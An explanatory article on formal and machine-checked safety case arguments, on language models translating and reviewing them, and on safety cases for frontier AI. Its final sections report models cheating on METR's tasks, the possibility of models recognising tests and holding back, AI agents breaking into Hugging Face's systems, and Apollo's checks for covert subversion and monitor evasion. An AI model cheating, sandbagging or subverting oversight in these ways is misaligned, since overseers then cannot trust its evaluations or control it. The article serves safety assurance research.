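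Evidence can also be about the wrong things. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe fits the second sentence, so it appears to support the first. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a common solution, which is to accept only observations of ravens as evidence about ravens. The same problem can arise in a safety case. The claim "whenever the plant needs protection, the system responds" is equivalent to "whenever the system does not respond, the plant does not need protection". Every day when the plant needs no protection and the system does not respond fits the second version, but a year of such days provides little evidence of how the system would respond in an emergency.

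Evidence can strongly favour a compound claim without supporting everything the claim implies. If somebody draws a playing card and reports that it is an ace, the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still one half. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that each part of a compound claim needs its own support. An assessor who reads that "the shutdown software is correct and fast enough" should therefore ask which tests measured its speed.

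Even when tests are relevant, how much they show depends on what people knew beforehand. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and people know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* without failing is only about 50 per cent. Airliners need a catastrophic failure rate of no more than about one in a billion hours, so showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. But if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that the system contains no critical faults, the same *n* hours make another 10*n* without a critical failure likely. The test log would be the same in both cases, so the assessor has to use other evidence to decide whether the earlier confidence was justified.

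The measured claim may be false. Hawkins and colleagues list ways software testing can fail to support a claim. Testers may depart from the procedure or test the wrong version, or somebody may corrupt the results before the analysis. In these cases the developers did not measure what they said they measured. If the test cases do not capture the safety requirements, or cover too little of the software, the measured claim can be true while the useful claim lacks support. Separating the claims helps an assessor decide whether to question the people who ran the tests or the people who chose them.

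### Which doubts can remain

Developers cannot remove every doubt. For example, they may design a system to withstand the failure of one sensor because past experience suggests that this is enough, but two sensors could still fail together. In Assurance 2.0, they can accept such an objection as a residual doubt.

For each residual doubt, the developers have to consider how likely it is that they were wrong to accept it and what the worst consequences would be. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the resulting risks into four levels:

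| Level | Meaning | Can it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One doubt alone poses a risk above the threshold for concern | No |
| Minor | One doubt alone is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Only if manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts is below the threshold in number and combined severity | Yes |
| Negligible | Many similar doubts are together below the threshold | Yes |

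Warnings from static analysis can differ in seriousness. A long list of complaints about programming style might be negligible. Warnings about possible crashes would be minor if the analysis tool cannot resolve them and a person has to decide whether each is a false alarm. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, ten of these might be acceptable, but not a hundred. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real fault, the risk of missing at least one is about 1 per cent for ten decisions and nearly 10 per cent for a hundred.

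The rules for evaluating the argument count each accepted doubt as false, so the top claim evaluates to true whether there are ten such doubts or a hundred. A program could easily count them, but somebody has to decide how many are acceptable, and Bloomfield and Rushby leave that threshold open. Developers also have an incentive to classify a doubt as minor when the alternative is to redesign the system.

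When a doubt arises from missing evidence, Hawkins and colleagues suggest asking what the evidence would probably have shown. For example, if nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, the assessor can ask how likely the analysis would be to find one. This is better than asking whether the missing analysis is important in general, because the assessor has to think about this particular program.

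### When silence counts as agreement

Bloomfield and Rushby chose to presume every step sound until somebody attaches a defeater, partly so that the automatic check could take people's judgements about soundness into account. This default saves effort but makes the tool's report ambiguous. Suppose two assessors split a 300-step case equally. One reads all 150 of her steps and finds nothing wrong, but the other stops after reading 20. No defeater is active, so the tool reports a closed argument even though nobody has assessed 130 of the steps.

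If each step needed explicit approval, as each document did in Rushby's 2010 scheme, the missing approvals would have blocked the top claim. But people under pressure can tick 130 boxes in a few minutes. Assessors would find it harder to write a short signed reason, like the ones experts wrote for the radiotherapy machine, without reading the step. Writing reasons would take longer, so a regulator might require them only for the steps that matter most.

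Bloomfield and Rushby expect old defeaters to save assessors time, because the developers may already have answered the assessors' doubts. But a list of the developers' doubts can steer an assessor towards the problems the developers thought of. She could avoid this by writing down her own objections before reading theirs.

### Judging premises one at a time

Rushby hoped in 2010 that a machine-checked argument would let people concentrate on each assumption and item of evidence in isolation. If the prover guarantees the reasoning, assessors can divide the premises among specialists, who need not read the rest. Graydon's example of execution times counts against this, because they may be good enough for one use but not for another.

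Some invented figures make the point clearer. A shutdown task takes 40 milliseconds when nothing interrupts it, and it has to finish within 100. Interruptions can add up to 70 milliseconds. The argument might use either of these rules:

```
measured_time <= 100
    IMPLIES meets_deadline

measured_time + longest_interruption <= 100
    IMPLIES meets_deadline
```

With the first rule, a prover wrongly concludes that the task meets its deadline. With the second rule it cannot conclude this, because 40 plus 70 is 110. Both arguments use the premise `measured_time = 40`. The second rule needs a time that excludes interruptions, because it adds them separately. A specialist who saw only the measurement might reject it when the argument uses it correctly, or accept it when the argument misuses it.

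A premise can also be true but give inadequate support for the conclusion drawn from it. For example, it may be true that the backup battery ran the protection system for eight hours at 20 degrees. If the argument uses this to show that the system will survive a power cut in winter, the assessor needs to know how the battery performs in the cold.

How good the evidence must be also depends on the claims it supports, because errors matter more for some claims than for others. Graydon notes that diagrams are thought to help readers trace evidence to the claims it supports. Rushby instead proposes removing a premise and rerunning the proof to see which conclusions fail. Graydon replies that this does not explain how to judge evidence whose errors are a matter of degree, such as a measured time that may be slightly too low.

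The prover can help with some of these cases if the assessor changes the number instead of deleting the premise. If interruptions add at most 50 milliseconds, the second rule still works until the measured time exceeds 50 milliseconds. The measurement of 40 can therefore be wrong by up to 10 milliseconds, and the assessor can ask the timing specialist whether that margin is enough. This method works only if the premise contains a number and the rule is right. Under the first rule, the margin would appear to be 60 milliseconds.

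Graydon's objection seems correct, and it limits how far the work can be divided. Specialists who judge the premises still have to read the formal part to find out what each premise is for and whether the rule that uses it makes sense.

### What advocates had shown by 2015

Graydon also surveyed the case for formalisation itself. He searched four digital libraries for papers on formal safety and security arguments, picked out 72 by title and abstract, and kept 20 after examining the full texts. One person made all the selections, and where a search returned too many results he looked only at the first sixty. He may therefore have missed some papers, but he wanted to know what kinds of proposals existed rather than how many.

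Six of the 20 papers stated or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusions, but none offered substantial evidence. Eleven suggested writing some or all of the argument in symbolic, deductive logic, but only one tried to show that the errors a prover catches occur in practice. It cited Greenwell and colleagues' review, which had found informal fallacies. Another four papers proposed formal rules for the structure of diagrams. They gave no evidence that authors often break such rules, and Graydon knew of no evidence that a simple manual review would miss these mistakes.

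One of the surveyed proposals resembles Rushby's division of labour. In *Security Requirements Engineering*, Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008) split a security argument into a formal outer part, which proves that the system can meet its requirements if certain assumptions hold, and an informal inner part, which gives reasons to believe those assumptions. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for the outer part and wanted to go straight to the inner one. Haley and colleagues answered that the outer part identifies the assumptions that need testing. Graydon points out that they did not explain why the outer part had to be formal to do this.

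Graydon's 2015 survey is good evidence that enthusiasm for formalisation had by then outpaced measurement of its benefits. It is not evidence that formalisation has no benefit, and Graydon writes that he hopes the proposals will prove worthwhile. He also found that nobody had established how often human reviewers overlook formal fallacies. This matters because a prover can add little if reviewers rarely overlook them.

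### Readers who cannot follow the logic

The drawbacks were just as uncertain. Software engineers learn formal logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not. Graydon warns that formalisation could make systems less safe if formal arguments are harder to understand and the misunderstandings cause more safety-related errors than the prover finds. Some advocates of formalisation recognised part of the problem. Brunel and Cazin, who proposed writing safety arguments in a logic of time in 2012, noted that the argument has to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in that logic.

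Rushby suggested an answer in 2013, two years before Graydon's paper. He distinguishes two purposes of a safety case, reasoning and communication, and agrees that a proof alone serves only the first. He sees communication as a dialogue. Because people tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe, he wants reviewers to challenge a case rather than just read it, which they can do by switching premises off and seeing which conclusions fail.

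This is a reasonable answer for an assessor who has the tool, some training and a few weeks to spend on the case. It is less helpful to others who need the argument. For example, a plant manager who wants to postpone a valve inspection has to find out which safety claims depend on it. If somebody showed her how, she could switch off the premise about inspections, and the prover would identify the claims that no longer follow. She would still need a plain-language explanation of what those claims mean and why the inspection matters to them, and somebody would have to keep that explanation consistent with the formulas.

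### Experiments that could settle the question

Graydon proposed five measurements, most of them experiments with volunteers:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Does automatic detection of formal fallacies help reviewers? | One group looks for informal fallacies only and another for both kinds. Compare their times, and count the formal fallacies that people miss. |
| How much work is formalisation? | Time volunteers as they formalise an argument, allowing for practice and previous expertise. |
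| Who can still read the argument? | Compare reading speed and comprehension for formal and informal versions, using people with the backgrounds of real readers. |
| Do formal argument patterns prevent mistakes? | Compare defects and time between people who fill in informal patterns and review them, and people who use a checking tool. |
| Does formalisation make evidence harder to judge? | Compare how long assessors take and how far they agree. |

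The last measurement uses agreement between assessors because researchers are unlikely to know the right answer. If assessors' judgements differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong, though assessors who agree could all be wrong.

The first measurement would turn Rushby's thought experiment, in which somebody slightly corrupts a sound case, into a real one. The result would depend heavily on which corruptions the researchers chose. In the control-system argument, for example, PVS would catch the deletion of the branch about H3 but miss a change of units in the fault tree for H2. A study that planted only deletions would therefore greatly overstate the prover's value, and one that planted only unit errors would greatly understate it. For a fair test, researchers need to know roughly how common each kind of fault is in real cases.

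None of the five measurements directly addresses over-reliance, where assessors examine a case less carefully because a tool has passed it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the opposite, arguing that a rigorous format lets experts concentrate on technical questions without being distracted by unmanaged doubts and disputed interpretations. Either effect is plausible, and even a modest loss of attention could cancel the tool's benefit.

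Suppose a safety argument has two formal faults and ten informal ones, and reviewers working without a prover find half of each kind, six in all. A prover finds both formal faults. If the reviewers use the time saved to find six informal faults, the total rises to eight. If the proof reassures them and they find only three, the total falls to five. If they find four, it stays at six. These numbers are invented, but whenever informal faults greatly outnumber formal ones, the total depends more on the reviewers' attention than on the prover's accuracy.

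Researchers could test this by planting informal faults in an argument and giving the same argument to two groups of assessors. Only one group would receive a tool's report that the argument is valid, consistent and free of active defeaters. If that group found fewer of the faults, the report would be making assessment worse.

Rushby borrows Steele and Knight's idea of a "certification accident", in which people approve an unsafe system because of a flaw in its safety case. He suggests looking for the hazards of a safety case as systematically as engineers look for those of the system. A clean report that assessors misread would be one such hazard. Toolmakers could reduce it by making the report list the steps no assessor has signed, the side-claims that rest on assumption alone and the number of doubts the developers have accepted, as well as stating that no defeaters are active.

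## Language models as translators and reviewers of arguments

Formalising an argument takes time and training, and the people who know a plant best may not know logic. Since 2023, researchers have tried giving parts of the work to language models. A model can translate an English claim into a formula for a solver to reason about, or it can review the English argument itself and report what seems wrong, without a solver. Someone can check a translation by comparing the formula with the original sentence, but if a reviewing model misses a problem, its report may show no sign of the omission.

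### Trusta and the warehouse vehicle

Chen, Deng and Du (2023) describe Trusta, an early tool of this kind. The desktop program uses a language model to divide claims into subclaims and translate each claim into a formula. A solver then checks whether each claim follows from its subclaims, and Trusta displays any counterexample.

The main example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods around a warehouse and must stop before hitting obstacles. Its sensors detect obstacles 3 metres away, and its top speed is 1 metre per second. It starts braking within 0.1 seconds, then slows by 0.18 to 0.5 metres per second every second. At top speed with the weakest braking, it travels less than 0.1 metres before braking and 2.78 metres while braking, so it stops within 2.88 metres, short of the obstacle.

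OpenAI's GPT-3.5 translated 15 of 20 claims from this argument. Those 15 needed the least interpretation because they already contained a number or an equation, but people still often had to rename variables, for example from `trolley_speed` to `v`, so that the formulas matched. The five it failed on were general statements such as "The goods on the shelf will not slide".

One of the human corrections changed a claim's meaning. In the English sentence, the friction force during braking is *less than* 0.5 newtons, and GPT-3.5 translated this literally. But a 1 kg load slowing at the maximum rate needs exactly 0.5 newtons to hold it in place, so the literal version does not follow from the premises. The corrected formula, "at most 0.5", is right, but the English sentence beside it is still wrong.

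The instructions to GPT-3.5 also required standard international units, which could prevent a mix-up like the one between hours and years in the fault tree for H2. But one of the three worked examples in the instructions left a fan's speed in revolutions per minute.

Chen and colleagues also had three models generate arguments in seven fields, and found that these were on average 50 to 80 per cent similar in meaning to arguments written by people. These figures measure only resemblance, and the human arguments could have been faulty too.

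Murugesan and colleagues added open-source language models to the plug-in for ASCE, Adelard's safety case editor, and gave them a smaller task. The models read each claim and fill in its object, property and environment, which s(CASP) later reasons about. The researchers describe this support as limited. Safety case authors can check three short fields against a sentence more easily than they can check a formula, but they still have to watch for inconsistent names.

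### A condition goes missing

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists several ways models mistranslate. They may misuse the formal language, make the claim stronger than the original sentence, cover only the common cases, or omit part of the sentence. An omission is particularly hard to notice when it makes the claim easier to prove.

The warehouse vehicle can illustrate this, with one invented change. Suppose the claim is "The vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle, and its goods do not slide." A full translation would be:

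```
x < s - v * dt  AND  force_needed < friction
```

Here `x` is the distance covered while braking, `s` the distance at which the sensors detect the obstacle, `v` the speed and `dt` the reaction time. Suppose the warehouse fits very smooth shelves, which can hold a 1 kg load against a force of only 0.39 newtons, while full braking needs 0.5 newtons. The solver finds this counterexample, and the proof correctly fails.

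If the model forgets the second half of the sentence, the formula becomes:

```
x < s - v * dt
```

The solver correctly proves this. The vehicle will stop in time, but its load may fall to the floor. Anyone who reads the English claim with a tick beside it will believe the solver has ruled out such a fall.

If a translation omits an entire premise, the proof usually fails, and somebody has a reason to investigate. Omitting part of a conclusion makes the proof easier, as does omitting a limit on a premise, for example by translating "the brakes work on a dry floor" as "the brakes work". An assessor may still find a clue to the omission in the list of premises that the proof used. In this example, none of them concerns friction, which is odd for a claim about sliding goods.

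### How often the meaning changes

Most measurements of machine translation into logic come from mathematics, where models write statements for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested translations without human ones to compare against, on the principle that a faithful translation of a false step should also be false. The researchers took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematical problems and had GPT-5.2 alter each one to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations.

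Often it was not. One correct step starts from 3^x = 5 and arrives at 45, while an altered version arrives at 51. Kimina, a model trained specifically for translation, allowed `x` to be any real number in the correct version but declared it a whole number in the altered one. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise was impossible and the prover could derive 51, just as PVS could derive anything from the two contradictory fault trees.

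Cornish and colleagues call it "silent correction" when a model translates a false step into a provable statement. All four specialised translators did this often. Goedel did it most often, and was also the best at translating correct steps. Developers train such models to produce statements that Lean can prove, so a tendency to repair errors is a likely side effect. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less.

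A language model's habit of repairing faulty steps as it translates an argument would be especially harmful in a safety case, because one reason to formalise the argument is to expose those steps. The assessor would receive a valid proof of an argument that differs from the original.

The test seems reliable, since human annotators who checked 219 items agreed with GPT-5.2 on 95.9 per cent of them about whether the alteration had worked. The test can show that a translator is unfaithful, but passing it does not prove faithfulness. A system that translated every correct step as "0 = 0" and every false one as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score, although its translations would not express what the original steps claimed.

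*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports a more direct figure, that a translator described only as "state-of-the-art" changed the meaning of 19.4 per cent of statements in ways that can pass Lean's basic checks. This is a rough indication at best. The paper's abstract says these checks caught 41.2 per cent of altered statements, but its results table gives 11.4 per cent for the checks and 41.2 per cent for attempting a proof.

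Some mistranslations cannot be detected from the sentence and the formula alone. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, point out that a mathematical statement takes part of its meaning from surrounding material and unstated conventions. Their benchmark has 460 statements with the relevant context, and nearly 5,000 links between English phrases and the matching parts of the formulas. Safety cases have the same difficulty, since "acceptable" may be defined 200 pages before the claim that uses it. Linking each phrase to its part of the formula would also help people find omissions. In the warehouse example, the phrase "its goods do not slide" would have nothing to link to.

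### Translating there and back

None of those measurements involved rules for operating machinery. The closest is a study of Texas law. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules into logic. The model then translated each formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. An SMT solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If they weren't, a model tried to identify which translation was wrong and repair it.

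Rules that still failed the check after repair showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. The researchers estimated the change by having another, smaller language model compare the original English with the version translated back from logic. The result therefore shows that the two automatic checks tend to agree, but not how often either is right.

Amrollahi and colleagues warn that the two formulas can match and both be wrong. In the warehouse example, if the first translation omits the sliding goods, translating it back into English will give something like "The vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle." A perfect translation of that sentence gives the same incomplete formula, and the solver confirms that the two formulas are equivalent. Only someone who compares the new sentence with the original can see the error. Both sentences are in English, so an engineer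 with no training in logic could make the comparison.

A mismatch may also mean that both formulas are fair readings of an ambiguous sentence. The person who made the claim then has to decide which one they meant.

### Models as judges of assurance cases

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested models on direct review. In this study, from November 2025, four models reviewed four assurance cases written by people, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. The models used four criteria from the GSN standard:

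- whether a reader can trace how the evidence supports the claims;
- whether the structure is correct, without circular arguments or unsupported claims;
- whether the argument is complete and clear enough to understand;
- whether the premises are sufficient for the conclusions, and which defeaters might undermine them.

The researchers gave the models either a bare request, step-by-step instructions, or instructions with an example of a human review. With five runs of everything, this produced 960 reviews. There was no agreed list of the faults in these cases, so nobody could count how many the models had found. Instead, one of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), following guidelines agreed with a colleague. With instructions and an example, the average ratings across the four criteria were:

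| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

The reviews were therefore detailed but only moderately useful. Some complained about supporting documents that the researchers had not given to the models.

The models also scored the cases themselves. Their average scores were similar, mostly around 3 out of 5, but they agreed on individual scores about as often as chance would predict, with results from −0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. This measure is strict, because it counts a 2 and a 3 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. Even so, an assessor could learn little from a model's score of 3 out of 5.

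The models got some plain facts about the diagrams wrong. In the pump's safety case, two claims are labelled G3 and only one of them lacks support, but Gemini reported that both lacked evidence. All four models sometimes missed unfinished claims and repeated labels, or referred to things that weren't in the case. A simple program can find every unfinished branch and repeated label in a fraction of a second, so there is no reason to use a language model for this.

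Models may be more useful for finding problems that a structural check cannot detect. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the Baidu case used the same test logs to support two claims, and that the logs might not cover both the design and the operation of the system. An assessor could check this by reading the logs.

The study cannot show whether the models were better or worse than human reviewers, because no group of people reviewed the same cases under the same conditions. People also disagree with each other, as the two reviewers did in the 2006 search for fallacies. The four models are several generations old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

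### Why a model's verdict is not a proof

When an SMT solver reports that a conclusion follows, it has shown that the formulas allow no counterexample. Some solvers can also output a proof for another program to check. A language model that calls an argument valid has written a plausible answer, perhaps with reasons, but nothing guarantees that the reasons are correct or that it considered every case. It may also answer the same request differently next time, which is why Yu and colleagues ran each request five times.

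Better models will make fewer mistakes, but their approval of an argument would still be a kind of testimony, and its weight would depend on their record with similar arguments. Researchers would need cases with known faults to establish that record, and Yu and colleagues did not have them.

Proposing defeaters is a safer job for a model than approving arguments, because people can judge an objection on its merits. If a model suggests that the two protection systems share a power supply, somebody can trace the cables. Yu and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 that used OpenAI's GPT models to propose defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* calls such work promising, but says that it covers a limited range of defeaters and still depends on human judgement. A 2025 review by Graydon and Lehman, which Yu and colleagues also cite, concluded that researchers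 could not yet say whether models are capable of assurance work.

Dismissing a false objection takes time, and under the rules of Assurance 2.0, each objection, or defeater, blocks the claim it targets until someone investigates it. A model that produced 200 objections overnight could therefore halt a safety case. Developers would then be tempted to dismiss objections in bulk, including the few good ones. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to grade such objections by machine. Automatic grading would save time, but a person might never see a good objection that received a low grade.

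### When one model does every job

A developer could use the same model to write an argument, translate it into logic and review the result. All three stages could then miss the same problems, even though each would look like a check on the one before. If the model omits a fire in the cable duct when it lists the hazards, it may well miss that hazard again when it reviews the argument. The translation would accurately reproduce the incomplete list, and the solver would find the argument valid.

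Suppose a model misreads one claim in ten, and a reviewer misses one misreading in five. If the reviewer's failures are independent of the cause of the misreading, 2 per cent of claims will contain an unnoticed error. But if half of the misreadings come from a habit that the reviewer shares, so that it misses all of those and a fifth of the rest, the figure is 6 per cent. The 2 per cent figure depends on the same assumption of independence as the two protection systems did.

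In *FaithformBench*, GPT-5.2 sorted mathematical steps into those that a prover could check and those that merely introduced a definition. When Cornish and colleagues asked it to check its own sorting, it found no errors. People who examined 200 of the steps disagreed with it on 4.5 per cent of them, although the researchers consider most of these disagreements harmless to the benchmark.

Using a different model for review should help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share misconceptions. In the study of Texas law, GPT-5.2 did not reliably identify which translation was wrong, and repairs improved when Claude was used for that step. This shows that Claude was better at the task, but not that the two models' errors are independent. To measure shared errors, researchers would have to give two models the same faulty arguments and count how often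 both miss the same fault.

### The same problem in mathematics

Mathematicians now face a similar problem on a large scale. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by one of its models (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with Lean-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal versions could contain errors.

A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Mohammad and Sheikh illustrate this with a standard result: a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. (A closed interval, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, is compact.) They give three Lean versions, all of which Lean accepts as well formed:

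- The correct version says that the set has a point where the function is at least as large as at every other point.
- Another omits the condition that the set is not empty. This version is false, because an empty set has no points at all, so an attempt to prove it would fail.
- The last says that for every point, the set has a point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, because each point can serve as its own answer.

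A prover would accept both the last version and the correct one, and only a reader who knows the theorem would see that the last version lacks the theorem's content.

Mathematicians have an advantage here over safety assessors. A proof may be hundreds of pages long, but the theorem is often only a few lines, and Lean users share a large library of definitions that many people have examined. They also start from a small set of agreed axioms. In a safety case, each document approval and each rule about hazards is a separate axiom, written for one plant. Assessors therefore have to compare every premise, as well as the conclusion, with the English.

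## Machine-checked arguments in safety cases for advanced AI

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have begun to write safety cases for them. The premises of these cases are unusually hard to judge because developers train a model instead of programming its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it afterwards to find out what it can do.

### How safety cases reached AI developers

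In August 2024, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced research on safety cases for models more advanced than any at the time. It considered existing models incapable of some severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to argue that those harms would not occur. In October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A month later AISI published a template for showing that a model has no offensive cyber capabilities. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the idea has since entered the International AI Safety Report and the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

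OpenAI went further after its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews.

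OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also worries about relying on lists of risks, which raises the long-standing problem that a hazard list may be incomplete.

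OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern how reliably they can monitor a model. One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A program can compare a perplexity score with a threshold, but people have to decide whether the score reliably indicates how hard a model will be to monitor.

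### An argument that a model lacks a capability

An argument that a model is safe because it cannot do something is called an inability argument. A short version has four premises:

- The model can cause the harm only if it has a certain capability.
- If the model has the capability and the testers draw out its full ability, it passes a certain test.
- The model did not pass the test.
- The testers drew out its full ability.

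In logical notation, the premises become:

```
causes_harm IMPLIES capable
capable AND full_ability_shown IMPLIES passes_test
NOT passes_test
full_ability_shown
```

The conclusion, `NOT causes_harm`, follows by contradiction. If the model caused the harm, it would have the capability, and since the testers drew out its full ability, it would have passed the test. It did not pass, so it does not cause the harm.

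A prover adds almost nothing here. The four symbols can be true or false in only 16 combinations, and a person can check by hand that just one of them makes all the premises true. In that combination, the model causes no harm.

Removing premises is more informative. If a reviewer removes any one of the four, exactly one combination remains in which the other three are true and the model causes harm. Each of these counterexamples corresponds to an objection that a critic might raise:

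| Premise removed | Counterexample | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| The harm requires the capability | The model lacks the capability but causes harm anyway | It could help an expert who is missing only one step |
| The test measures the capability | The model has the capability and shows its full ability, but fails | The test tasks are unlike a real attack |
| The model did not pass | The model has the capability and passes | The testers scored some successes as failures |
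| The testers drew out its full ability | The model has the capability but fails because it did not show it | It lacked suitable tools, or recognised the test and held back |

The last objection is a practical concern for developers. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to block progress if they do so too often.

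None of these objections is about the logic. The solver can produce the counterexamples, but it cannot determine whether any of them describes the real model. Writing out the premises still has some value, because they are easy to skip. Feakins and colleagues criticise AISI's cyber template for offering evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two. A developer who had to fill in all four premises would see what was missing. But a developer could also fill the gap with one sweeping rule, `NOT passes_test IMPLIES NOT causes_harm`, which the prover would accept.

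### Scoring a model that cheats

A measurement of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain the premise "The model did not pass the test" can be. Of the four premises, this one looks the easiest to establish, since somebody ran the test and recorded the result.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by trying to get a passing result in a way the task did not allow. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

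Suppose a developer argues that a certain cyber attack would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, so a model with a shorter time horizon cannot carry it out. The formal premise is `horizon(sol) < 16`. The limit is invented, but the estimates are METR's:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimate | 95 per cent confidence interval | Is the estimate under 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
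| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – | No |

A solver can compare each figure with 16 immediately. It cannot decide which figure belongs in the formula, and there are reasons for and against each one:

- Counting cheating as failure makes sense because a cheating run does not show that the model could have done the task properly. But it does not show that the model couldn't have.
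- Counting it as success may exaggerate the model's skill at the intended task. For a cyber attack, however, the result may matter more than the method, and finding a way around the rules of a test could be evidence of the very skill the developer is worried about.
- Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

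METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This guards against overstating what a model can do, but in a safety case the dangerous mistake is to understate it. A developer who copied the standard figure into an inability argument would therefore be using the figure most favourable to the conclusion, perhaps without realising it.

The developer could write a stricter premise, that the upper end of the confidence interval is under 16 hours. That premise would fail however the testers scored the cheating, since even the lowest of the three estimates has an interval that reaches 40 hours. But somebody has to choose the stricter premise, and its failure would not show that the model can carry out the attack, because the true horizon could be as low as 5 hours if cheating counts as failure.

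Even if the figure of 11.3 hours were reliable, the rule that uses it would still be flawed. The prover applies the rule even though a model with that horizon may sometimes complete a 16-hour task and an attacker can keep trying.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and judged the model's capabilities using other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows more than twenty times someone's weight once they put on boots. If a developer entered two of the estimates as values of `horizon(sol)`, a consistency check would expose the disagreement, as it did with the two fault trees for H2, but it would report no problem if the developer entered only the convenient estimate.

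### When a model has the capability

Once a model can do something dangerous, developers need a different argument. OpenAI wrote in November that it cannot yet fully rely on its models' alignment (their tendency to act as their developers intend). During training, it depends heavily on containing and monitoring them. The premises of such an argument are about what the models do and whether anyone would notice.

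OpenAI has also signed agreements with four outside organisations whose assessments will complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans of one of them, Apollo Research. Its team will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion, by assessing four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
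- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

These claims could all be true while a model attempts subversion for the first time next month, so they do not imply that it never will. Formalisation does show how two of them depend on each other. Nobody can observe directly that the models have never attempted subversion. People can only observe that they have not detected any, and they need a further premise to get from there to the claim:

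```
attempted IMPLIES detected
NOT detected
```

A prover can derive `NOT attempted` from these lines. This is the same pattern as "if the model had the capability, it would have passed the test", and the dispute is again about the first line. Apollo's last claim supports that line but is weaker than it, because monitors may miss reasoning that they could in principle have detected.

The absence of alarms is weak evidence that no subversion occurred if the model has learned during training to hide the signs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes an analysis of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment.

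Outside readers of Apollo's reports may not see all the evidence for its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Where evidence has been removed, outside readers see a conclusion without its evidence, much as Rushby's `good_doc` axioms record that a document was approved without including the document.

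### Evidence from development

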